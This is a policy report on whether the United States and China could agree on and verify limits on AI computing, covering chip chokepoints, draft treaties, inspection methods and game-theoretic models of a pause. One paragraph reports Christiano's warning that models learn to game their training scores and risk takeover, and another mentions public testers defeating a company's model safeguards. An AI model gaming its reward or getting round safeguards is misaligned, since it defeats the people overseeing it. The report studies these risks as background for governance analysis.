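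In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. He described the promise once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering only major operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December.

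Like the 1963 hotline, these steps may prevent a misunderstanding but do not limit anything. They are weak evidence about the prospects of a compute treaty, because a government that fears only accidents and hackers would want them as much as one that fears losing control of AI.

The official statements hardly mention a further fear, that American AI will become powerful enough to threaten a rival's survival as a state. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how a rival that expects this might attack first, even at some risk of nuclear war. They doubt that so great an advantage is possible, but a government can act on a mistaken fear. They also explain why American promises would do little to reassure such a rival. The United States could break a promise with few consequences once it was far stronger, and a later president may want different things from the one who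 made it.

A Chinese leader with this fear and a British leader with Burnham's could both want a limit on computing, but they would want different treaties. The British leader would want to limit everyone's most advanced models, while the Chinese leader would want to limit the American lead and might think that a treaty freezing the present balance would make things worse. The 1946 dispute over atomic bombs was similar, because both sides agreed about the weapon but feared each other.

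### What researchers disagree about

Governments negotiating over ozone had a joint assessment by about 150 scientists. The nearest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, to which 33 countries contributed. It records that experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is and how soon it might happen. That disagreement had not narrowed by November 2026.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". His reasoning, as reported in Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), is that developers reward models for scoring well, which is not quite the same as helping people, and that the models are learning to game the scoring.

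In the same month, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how slowly people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. They expect capabilities to keep improving fast, and they take seriously the prospect of AI doing AI research. But they do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence, partly because they see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They consider society's resilience the most neglected defence.

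Both sides think AI is advancing quickly and could do great harm, but they disagree about what turns capability into harm. Christiano argues that the training process itself produces the danger, in which case a cap on training would at least slow it. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the harm depends much more on how institutions adopt AI and how well prepared they are, which a cap on training would barely affect. A government that hears both arguments has a respectable reason to delay, as a fishing state does when scientists cannot agree why the stock is shrinking.

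They also leave the danger point unknown, and not knowing the danger point was enough to prevent cooperation in the Magdeburg experiments. Nobody has shown how much computation it would take to train a model that people could not control, or even whether the danger point should be measured in computation. The proposed thresholds, which Scholefield and colleagues describe as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, are not estimates of that point.

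Closer testing of models is not yet reliable either. Small changes in how testers phrase a question can alter a model's results, and the AI Security Institute has said that tests cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues describe a suggestion by the researcher Luca Righetti to ask first what evidence would convince a sceptical official, and then design the test. Such evidence might be a randomised trial of whether amateurs could make a biological weapon with a model's help. The 1988 ozone findings moved governments because they were measurements, so this approach seems a better use of a joint scientific body than another average of expert opinion.

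How leaders judge the danger also changes the kind of problem they face, because it affects whether their country gains by cheating. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to a country. If it secretly races ahead while its rival holds back, it gains 10 if the AI stays under control and loses 100 if it does not. If leaders put the chance of losing control at 1%, racing has an expected value of 8.9 and the country will cheat. At 10%, the expected value is −1 and it will not. Racing and restraint are worth the same at about 6.4%.

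A government below that figure faces a malign problem. A government above it faces the arms race in which each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. It may still race if it thinks its rival is below the figure, because it would then bear the risk even if it held back. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) treats AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, but acknowledges work that finds one only under some assumptions, and an argument that a race to superintelligence is a problem of trust. Judging by their public statements, Trump's government is well below the figure and Burnham's may be above it.

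### Who could defeat a limit

Computing looks promising for a treaty because few firms make what it depends on. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that two of the three inputs to AI, algorithms and data, are easy to copy or steal. The third, computing power, comes through a supply chain with several chokepoints.

| Stage | Main firms | Rough share | Where |
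|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines for the most advanced chips | ASML | All | Netherlands |
| Making the most advanced chips | TSMC | About 90% | Taiwan |
| High-speed memory for AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all | South Korea, United States |
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia | 80 to 90% of those sold to other firms | United States |
| Cloud computing of all kinds | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | About 60% of spending | United States |
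| Laboratories with the strongest public models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | (no agreed measure) | United States |

The percentages are industry estimates from 2024 and 2025, and the lower rows are the least certain. Nvidia's share is smaller if the total includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

A country in this table has leverage but is not necessarily decisive. The Netherlands can stop others from getting new lithography machines, but it could not defeat a cap on training by staying out, because it has few large data centres. Its refusal would matter a great deal for a cap on chip stocks, since the other parties could not control the supply of new chips without it. The same is true of Taiwan, which makes most of the chips. But Taiwan could probably not sign the treaty, because most states, including the United States and China, do not recognise it as a state.

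The United States and China are decisive under all three kinds of limit. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters they could identify, and China 15%. Either could build models beyond any proposed threshold while everyone else held back. Countries such as the United Arab Emirates, which is building very large data centres with American chips, are like the lake country whose discharge was still growing. Their consent will matter more in ten years than it does now, and the United States can influence it through the supply of chips.

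Three developments make this concentration less useful. One is the spread of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The figure rests on benchmark scores and leaves out models that laboratories have not released, so the true gap may be wider. A treaty can't recall a model that thousands of people have already copied, so a cap on training would have to take effect before open models reached a dangerous level. If the gap held steady, they would reach it about three months after closed models did.

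Remote access is another, since a Chinese laboratory can rent Nvidia's chips in a data centre abroad instead of owning them. In November the US Commerce Department moved to restrict such rentals, and AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that remote access "has been curtailed". Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If so, the three-month gap depends partly on American chips, and the chokepoints still have some effect. Remote access also means that a treaty must count chips by who uses them as well as by where they are.

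The most serious problem for an agreement on computing is that each level of capability takes less computation to reach over time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips a month to train today could be matched in four years with about 156 chips in the same time. The paper's range of five to 14 months gives between about 13 and 930 chips. Almost any government, and many companies, could assemble 156 chips, so the number of parties able to defeat the agreement would grow from a handful to more than a hundred.

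Many proposals therefore let the parties lower the threshold. Miotti and Wasil propose that they meet at least once a year, and Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion to revise the threshold every couple of months. To keep pace with an eight-month halving, an annual meeting would have to cut the limit by about 65% each time. No regime described so far has tightened its rules nearly that fast. A treaty could slow the halving by also restricting research, as Scher and colleagues propose, but research is much harder to detect than a data centre.

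Concentration therefore means that, for perhaps a few years, two governments and a few suppliers could control the largest training runs without the consent of a hundred others. This arrangement is close to the small coalition in Barrett's model. Unlike the coalition of four, the two governments could expect to receive a large part of the benefit themselves, if they believed it was real.

### What the United States and China would give up

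The ledger used earlier for ozone and climate has to be mostly in words rather than numbers here, because nobody has published a credible estimate of what a limit on computing would cost either country.

| Entry | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Less risk of losing control; no Chinese surprise | Less risk of losing control; no American dominance |
| Cost of restraint | The lead in AI, and part of the revenue from chips and data centres | The chance to catch up, and part of a fast-growing industry |
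| Substitutes | Existing models and smaller, specialised ones | The same |
| Private gains | Perhaps laboratories already at the top, if a cap shuts out challengers | Perhaps domestic chipmakers, if the treaty leaves them room |
| Payments | Could offer chips or access to models | Could receive them |
| Penalty for staying out | Little that others could impose | More chip controls, though many already apply |

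The sums involved are large. Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in one quarter, about 93% of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Chatham House, a London think tank, cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies' capital spending would reach $527 billion in 2026. It puts private AI investment in the United States at $110 billion and expected AI investment in China to reach $98 billion in 2025, though the Chinese figure seems to include public money.

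Revenue is a poor measure of the cost, however. A cap on the largest training runs would leave firms free to sell chips for running existing models, so Nvidia would lose only part of its sales. A cap on chip stocks could cost it most of them. The view of Kapoor and colleagues implies that a training cap would be fairly cheap for some years, because organisations have yet to absorb the models they have. (It implies a small benefit too.)

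A rough calculation suggests that the two sides disagree about the risk of disaster more than the cost of a treaty. Suppose a treaty cost the United States $500 billion a year, about as much as the cloud companies' capital budget. American agencies commonly value preventing one death at about $10 million, which puts the lives of 340 million Americans at $3,400 trillion. The treaty would then be worth its cost if it lowered the yearly chance of a disaster that killed everyone by about one in 7,000. Anyone who shares Christiano's fear will find that cost trivial, provided the treaty works, while anyone who thinks the chance is zero will find any cost too high. The cost-benefit comparison for ozone also depended mainly on the expected benefit, but the EPA could estimate that benefit from a dose of radiation and a rate of skin cancer.

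Military value is harder to bargain over than money. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The treaties described earlier fit their claim. The naval powers that gave up battleships could build cruisers, and the superpowers that gave up medium-range missiles on land kept others at sea and in the air. The claim is hard to test, though, because one can nearly always find some substitute after a treaty has succeeded. For AI, whether a substitute exists depends on what the treaty limits. An army barred from training a larger model could still use the ones it has, along with small models built for one job, but it would have no substitute for a lead over its rivals in AI.

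Whether the United States keeps that lead depends on the form of the limit. If both countries froze their chip stocks at early 2025 shares, the United States would keep five times as much computing power as China. Japan left the 1922 naval treaty over a much smaller inequality. An equal cap on training runs would look fairer to China, but the United States would have to give up much more.

The obvious side payment to China is chips, in exchange for restraint in how it uses them. Like the nuclear help promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the chips would also make it easier to break out of the agreement. China may not want them much. The H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, is the best that China can buy under licence, and Bessent described "a paucity of orders" as Chinese firms build their own, though he thinks those firms are many years behind. Judging by Moonshot's worries, Chinese laboratories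 seem keener on American chips than their government is.

Access to models and computing could be a stronger inducement for other countries. Chatham House finds that many of them care more about getting AI infrastructure than about regulating it. The researcher Cullen O'Keefe has proposed "Chips for Peace", in which members regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI widely and deny essential inputs to countries that stay out. Denying inputs resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, and AI chips are a narrow enough class of goods to make it practical. But the United States already denies China its best chips, so it can hardly use that penalty as a threat, though it can offer to lift it.

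Chatham House concludes that enforceable limits are politically untenable at present for both the United States and China. The United States does not want to bind an industry it dominates, and China cannot accept inspectors with access to its models and training. Chatham House expects serious governance only after a crisis has made inaction more damaging. Earlier shocks give limited support to that expectation, since the agreements that quickly followed them were modest.

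### Comparing AI with earlier weapons

Dasdan has published the most systematic comparison of AI with weapons that states have managed to control. Dasdan grades each on eight dimensions and makes clear that every grade is a personal judgement.

| Dimension | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, mainly military | High, military | Extreme, military and economic |
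| Convergence of motives | Mainly military, beside a large civilian industry | Mainly military, beside civilian power | Military and economic together |
| Separating civilian from military use | Possible to a limited extent | Limited; enrichment partly visible | Impossible |
| Verification | Inspected chemical plants; nothing for biology | Observable materials | Hard for software; large-scale computing partly visible |
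| Cost to reputation | High | Mixed | Low; AI brings prestige |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Partial | None |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | High at the frontier, lower for copying |
| Time to reach a treaty | Decades | Decades | Possibly shorter, by conjecture |

Dasdan concludes that AI is less favourable for coordination on most of the eight, and thinks the mixing of economic and military uses is the most important obstacle. A government could give up nerve gas without giving up its chemical industry, but a limit on military AI would also restrict the civilian economy.

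That obstacle is real, but the table counts it more than once. Strategic value, convergence and separability all depend largely on AI having both civilian and military uses, so a tally of dimensions makes the case look stronger than it is. The table also puts chemical and biological weapons in one column, which hides the contrast between them that matters most to an inspector. Dasdan grades AI as a whole, while a treaty would limit something narrower. For training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, the table's remarks on the visibility of large-scale computing and the barriers at the frontier are fairly encouraging, and existing models are at least a partial substitute for the models those runs would produce.

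The paper also combines grades for how severe each problem is into a "Tragedy Index", on which governing AI breakthroughs scores worse than climate change or nuclear weapons. Dasdan calls the index a heuristic. Computer-checked proofs confirm its arithmetic but not the grades that go into it, so a negotiator should not treat the ranking as a measurement.

Other researchers have relied on the nuclear case alone. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it and collected the main objections. These are that AI, unlike a warhead, is a general-purpose technology, that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead the work, that experts disagree about the risk, and that the technology changes quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that many uses of the analogy do not require AI and nuclear weapons to be alike. Nuclear history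 supplies concepts for describing a rivalry, makes it possible to discuss radical proposals, and shows what has failed. Researchers also learn something when they find that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it does not justify using that history to make forecasts. The review is also skewed towards people who find the analogy useful, because Hatz included only works that used nuclear cases or theory to make recommendations about AI.

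Two of the lessons Hatz reports bear directly on computing. Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. A freeze on chip stocks might look the same to China. Boudreaux and colleagues also think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. On this view, the United States and China are unlikely to agree on AI until they share some idea of a stable balance.

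The analogy is weakest in its comparison of chips to uranium, which is the part that advocates of compute limits rely on most. Physics largely fixes how much uranium or plutonium a bomb needs, and inspectors have been able to use similar figures for decades. But the amount of computation needed for a dangerous model, whatever it is, falls every year.

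## Inspection and exit in an agreement on computing

Inspectors can count chips much as they once counted missiles, but a count alone does not show whether a country is keeping to a limit on training. The same chip can run an existing model for customers one hour and help train a new model the next. One of the most detailed draft agreements, by Scher and colleagues, therefore has rules on where chips may be located and how they may be used.

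### A draft agreement and its authors' doubts

| What the draft limits | Threshold | Rule above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in one place or network | 16 H100s or the equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | The chips must be in a declared site that inspectors monitor |
| Training a new model | 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
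| Training a new model | 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. These times assume faster, less precise arithmetic than the earlier table of thresholds. The ban would cover training on a scale that companies had already passed by mid-2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous.

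A council would run the agreement, starting with only the United States and China, each with a veto. Members would ban research into better training methods and faster AI chips. If any country, member or not, tried to build a superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. The other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. The threat may be believable against a small state, but if the United States or China carried it out against the other, it would be attacking a nuclear power.

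In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that their draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but that advances in AI could weaken it. They accept that the political will does not exist, and they call their numbers guesses. The drawbacks they list include lost benefits from AI, the end of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information and new powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They give a treaty precedent for almost every article, but note that a precedent shows only that a clause is feasible, not that it will work.

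### Which checks exist already

| Method | State of development | Closest treaty precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their locations | Could begin now | Lists of warships in 1922; missile locations under START I |
| Visits, cameras and seals at data centres | Could begin now | Nuclear inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Satellite images and electricity supply | Works now for large sites | Satellites watching missile silos |
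| Detailed power readings that reveal training | Computer models and bench measurements | Telling nuclear tests from earthquakes |
| Recording data that enters and leaves a site | Design on paper | Watching the gate at Votkinsk |
| Records of training runs, with some runs repeated as a check | Companies keep records; repeating runs is a proposal | Missile-test data shared under START I |
| Controls built into chips | Proposed, and years from being secure | None close |

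Under the draft agreement, each country would register its clusters within 120 days, update the register every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Because few firms make AI chips, their sales records would expose many omissions from the register. Smuggled chips are harder to trace, and Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s have been smuggled into China. A data centre with 100,000 of them could reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours.

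A site that large would be hard to hide, since the chips alone would draw about 70 megawatts. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of more than 10,000 chips to be found on the first day and those of more than 1,000 by the tenth. Clusters of 16 to 100 chips could take two years to find.

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could immediately start making visits to count chips and install cameras. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), inspectors could also check chips' serial numbers and activity logs, look for tampering and read the records of large training runs. The nuclear inspectorate, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals around the world, shows that inspection can work on a large scale. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that visits take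 a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a judgement that the strictest audits, which include short-notice visits and destructive tests of sample chips, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Recruiting inspectors may also be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

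It is harder to find out what the chips are doing. Training makes many chips work and pause in step, which can leave a pattern in the electricity they use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) treats detection as a statistical test of whether a meter's readings fit the work the operator has declared. The equipment between the chips and the meter can blur the pattern, particularly if it stores energy. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements taken closer to the chip. Some of the recordings it cites are of training hidden inside ordinary use. This kind of monitoring is still laboratory research, and an inspector could not yet install the equipment and trust the result.

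*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would record traffic on a data centre's link to the outside world for later checking. It would monitor what enters and leaves the data centre but not the computation inside, much as the inspectors at the Votkinsk missile factory watched the gate but not the production line.

Records may be the quickest source of evidence. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that AI companies already save logs of their experiments, and that most record employees' screens and keystrokes, so auditors would need little more than permission to read them. But these logs come from the company under inspection. Inspectors could catch false entries by repeating a sample of the declared runs, but this would not reveal runs the company had left out.

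Chips with built-in controls might eventually make many visits unnecessary. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a scenario called Plan A in which factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections. Chips would eventually carry software that let either the United States or China stop them from running, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip controls that could withstand a capable government.

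Researchers differ in how optimistic they are that an agreement on computing could soon be verified. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years with a serious effort. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that cheats could probably get around both chip controls and outside sensors until research makes substantial progress. These views are compatible because in both, success depends on work that governments have yet to do. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the US–China dialogue on AI to prepare verification measures. Scher and Thiergart add that it may be very difficult to build checks that resist a cheat who has highly capable AI.

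### What the inspectors would learn

Inspection that reveals enough to deter cheating may also reveal too much for a state to accept. The problem is severe for data centres, which hold customers' data, military work and the weights of trained models. Weights are the numbers that define a model, so an inspector who copied them would have the model.

Under the draft's safeguards, inspectors could not take away storage devices or data, and staff would read training data under supervision. Military sites could have more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. Baker and colleagues also propose thorough vetting of the monitoring equipment, since a device that reads a data centre's traffic could leak the centre's secrets.

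But the draft also requires the agreement's technical body to give everything it learns to the United States and China, which protects secrets less than telling members only whether a country is complying. Scher and colleagues expect both governments to insist on judging the evidence for themselves. They are probably right, but sharing the evidence makes the agreement harder for a company with valuable secrets to accept. The training code for new runs would reveal less than it might seem to, because large permitted runs could use only methods on an approved list. Existing models and military work would be more exposed.

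The draft's rule for surprise inspections is weaker because they need the consent of the whole council, so China or the United States could veto an inspection on its own territory. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose instead that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. This rule seems better, though the two governments may refuse to give up the veto.

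### A pause between a leader and a follower

Inspection also has to be quick, and Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two countries to find out how quick. The model applies most directly to Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040.

The follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, which is the spread of the leader's methods. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower catches up. If the leader stops, the follower draws level after

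*T* = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)

months, where *G* is the gap, *a* is the follower's own monthly progress and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Suppose the gap is 100 points, the follower's own research adds 3 points a month and diffusion closes 10% of the gap. The follower gains 13 points a month at first, but only 5 a month once the gap is down to 20. It needs about 15 months to catch up, whereas it would need fewer than eight at its initial speed. In Gan's main example, which also lets research speed up over time, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

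The two governments then face a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives the payoff to one of them.

| | The rival pauses | The rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| This country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Each country values survival at 1 and full control of AI at 4. If both pause or both advance, each has half the control, so survival is worth 3 in total. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. Each country's expected payoff is therefore 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5, if both pause, and 0.6 × 3 − 0.8, or 1.0, if both advance. Each gains 1.5 if both keep to a pause instead of advancing.

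A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds. If its rival finds out in time and restarts, both are back in the race and the cheater gets 1.0. A country that complies gets 2.5, so cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%.

If monitoring would find a cheat at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance of finding it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Reaching 32% requires *m* × *w* to be 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the pause, so *m* can be at most 0.0556. At that rate, reaching 32% takes 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months. If the rival has less time than that to find the cheat, adequate monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

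Gan's response window, *w*, begins when the cheating starts, so it includes the months before anyone notices. Elsewhere in this report, "response window" means only the time left after detection, which is shorter.

### Why more computing power shortens the window

During the pause, both countries stop improving their models, so the visible gap between them stays the same, but they keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. A secret programme that starts later in the pause therefore has more chips and takes less time to catch up.

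| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Changing the assumptions moves the date:

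| Change to the main example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

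Matched safety research makes the joint pause safer, so each country gains more from it and is less tempted to cheat. With monitoring at half the cost, the limit of 31.8 months instead comes from the length of Gan's pause, which ends at month 36, before a country that started cheating after month 31.8 could catch up. A longer pause would probably allow only a few more months of cooperation. All these dates fall well short of the five years in Plan A.

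The window would keep shrinking under a cap on training runs alone, but not if the two countries also stopped adding chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the council limit chip production for a similar reason. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* calls chips that accumulate during a pause "dry tinder", because they could make progress faster and more dangerous when it resumes.

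### How far to trust the dates

The shrinking window follows from the growth in computing power and is easy to believe, but the dates depend on numbers that Gan chose. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project. So is the estimate that AI, at full speed, would take 18 months to go from automating the engineering work of AI research to surpassing human scientists. Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control, and describes the chances of catastrophe and the costs as illustrative.

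The assumption about how much research the follower does matters a great deal for the United States and China. In the main example, the follower does only as much research as 1.7% of the leader's computing power could support, and gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. By the estimate cited earlier, China had about a fifth as much computing power in large AI clusters as the United States. Gan's closest alternative case, in which the follower's research corresponds to about 18% of the leader's computing power, allows only 2.5 months of cooperation. That may be too pessimistic, because not all of China's chips are used for research, but the main example's 18.9 months looks optimistic.

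Monitoring can make cheating unattractive without preventing it. With a 32% chance of being caught in time, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A government that fears extinction would want a stricter standard, but cutting the success rate to 10% at the start of the pause would require each country to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what it gains.

The threat to resume racing may not be believable either. In Gan's wider simulation, an immediate race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, and a leader that believed this would rather let the follower cheat than race. With that simulation's risks, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. It starts working at month 6.1 because safety research has by then made a race less deadly.

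The model leaves out false alarms, secret findings and changes in investment during the pause. In it, being overtaken is a decisive loss, although in the main example the leader would still surpass human scientists first. The model includes the resources that inspection uses but not the danger of exposing secrets. It also omits regular renewal of the agreement, which might make cooperation easier.

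### Deciding when the limit ends

A ban on poison gas has no natural end, but most supporters of a limit on AI want to lift it once they know how to proceed safely. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, by Lennart Finke, looked for precedents in eight treaties:

- the Washington Naval Treaty
- the Non-Proliferation Treaty
- the Biological Weapons Convention
- the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty
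- the ozone treaties, counted as one
- START I
- the Paris Agreement
- the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons

None of the treaties sets conditions for judging its purpose complete and ending the whole agreement. A few had a fixed term, but the treaties' exit provisions mainly describe how one state can leave.

Finke therefore considers what could trigger a rise in the computing limit, and calls such a trigger a relaxation condition. A good condition would track the real danger, and everyone could tell when the parties had met it.

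| Relaxation condition | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Developers can prepare to race on that day |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Governments and experts may weigh the risks differently |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Somebody could stage an incident to keep the limit |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | It needs perhaps unprecedented cooperation |

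The best measure of danger is also the hardest to agree on. One possible test is whether anyone in a contest can make a model produce harmful answers. Finke cites a company whose paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to defeat its safeguards, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the company opened the challenge to the public, several people defeated the safeguards on all ten within five days. Scher and colleagues suggest broader conditions for lifting the limits, including a record of solving safety problems over several years, but leave the details open.

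Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would propose the conditions. If the parties could not agree on them within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. This postpones the hardest question. Governments did the same for ozone, signing a framework in 1985 and setting limits two years later. But a government that wanted to race again could refuse to agree. Automatic renewal would require that government to act if it wanted to get out, though fewer states might join.

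### Testing a four-month notice period

Finke would let a party leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement buys enough chips to match the members and begins building a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice at once could resume work before the outsider was ready. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up.

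That reasoning protects the member that leaves. Four months' notice is also enough for the member left behind, provided that the one leaving obeys the rules until its notice ends. In Gan's model, a follower at month 24 of the pause needs 5.7 months to catch up, so the notice period gives the leader almost ten months' warning in total. The leader can also give notice on the same day and resume at the same time, so it need never lose its lead.

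Suppose instead that the follower secretly starts work two months before it gives notice. It catches up 3.7 months after the notice, about a week before a leader that obeys the agreement may resume work. Twelve months' notice would be worse, because it would bind the leader for more than eight months after it lost its lead. Inspectors must therefore keep working throughout the notice period, and the other parties need the right to resume as soon as they find a breach. These terms matter more than whether the notice lasts four months or six. Gan's figure of 6.89 months depends on the cost of finding hidden work, so it is not a minimum notice period.

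Scher and colleagues would require a country that withdraws to give 12 months' notice and to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. It would still face attack if it tried to build a superintelligence. These terms remove most of the danger from withdrawal, along with most of the reason to withdraw. The United States and China would be unlikely to accept them unless they already feared AI more than they feared each other.

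### Whether a computing limit can last

Critics of computing limits argue that better algorithms will soon make any fixed threshold obsolete. Scher and colleagues accept much of this. At the rate of progress they assume, which is close to the one given earlier, in four years 16 H100s could do in nine days what would take them two years now. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind most language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Another jump might come with little warning, and a different approach to AI might need few special chips.

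Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) reply in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that experts can lower the threshold whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less computation than before. This would keep the limit tied to what models can do, but the tests are imprecise, and a secret model would go untested. At the average rate of progress, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would also have to fall to 10²² in a little over four years, and inspectors would then be looking for a computation that 16 chips could finish in a week.

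Scher and colleagues would ban the research itself. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and place auditors in the riskiest organizations. The precedent is a centre that governments set up in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. Inspectors could also treat an unfamiliar method in a permitted training run as a sign of banned research. These measures might stop large projects, but Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

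AI that does research is a further problem for the ban. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 could not obviously do much to advance superintelligence, so their draft concentrates on training. Later models are far more capable, so an agreement made now would also need to monitor what people do with existing models. Scher and colleagues consider this much harder than monitoring training.

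The past rate of progress may overstate the problem, because laboratories were free to run large experiments. A limit on training would probably slow the search for better methods even without a research ban. Nobody knows by how much, so a government should not expect a computing limit alone to last longer than about four years. Finke's five-year term is close to that, but the agreement might need its replacement ready before the term ends.
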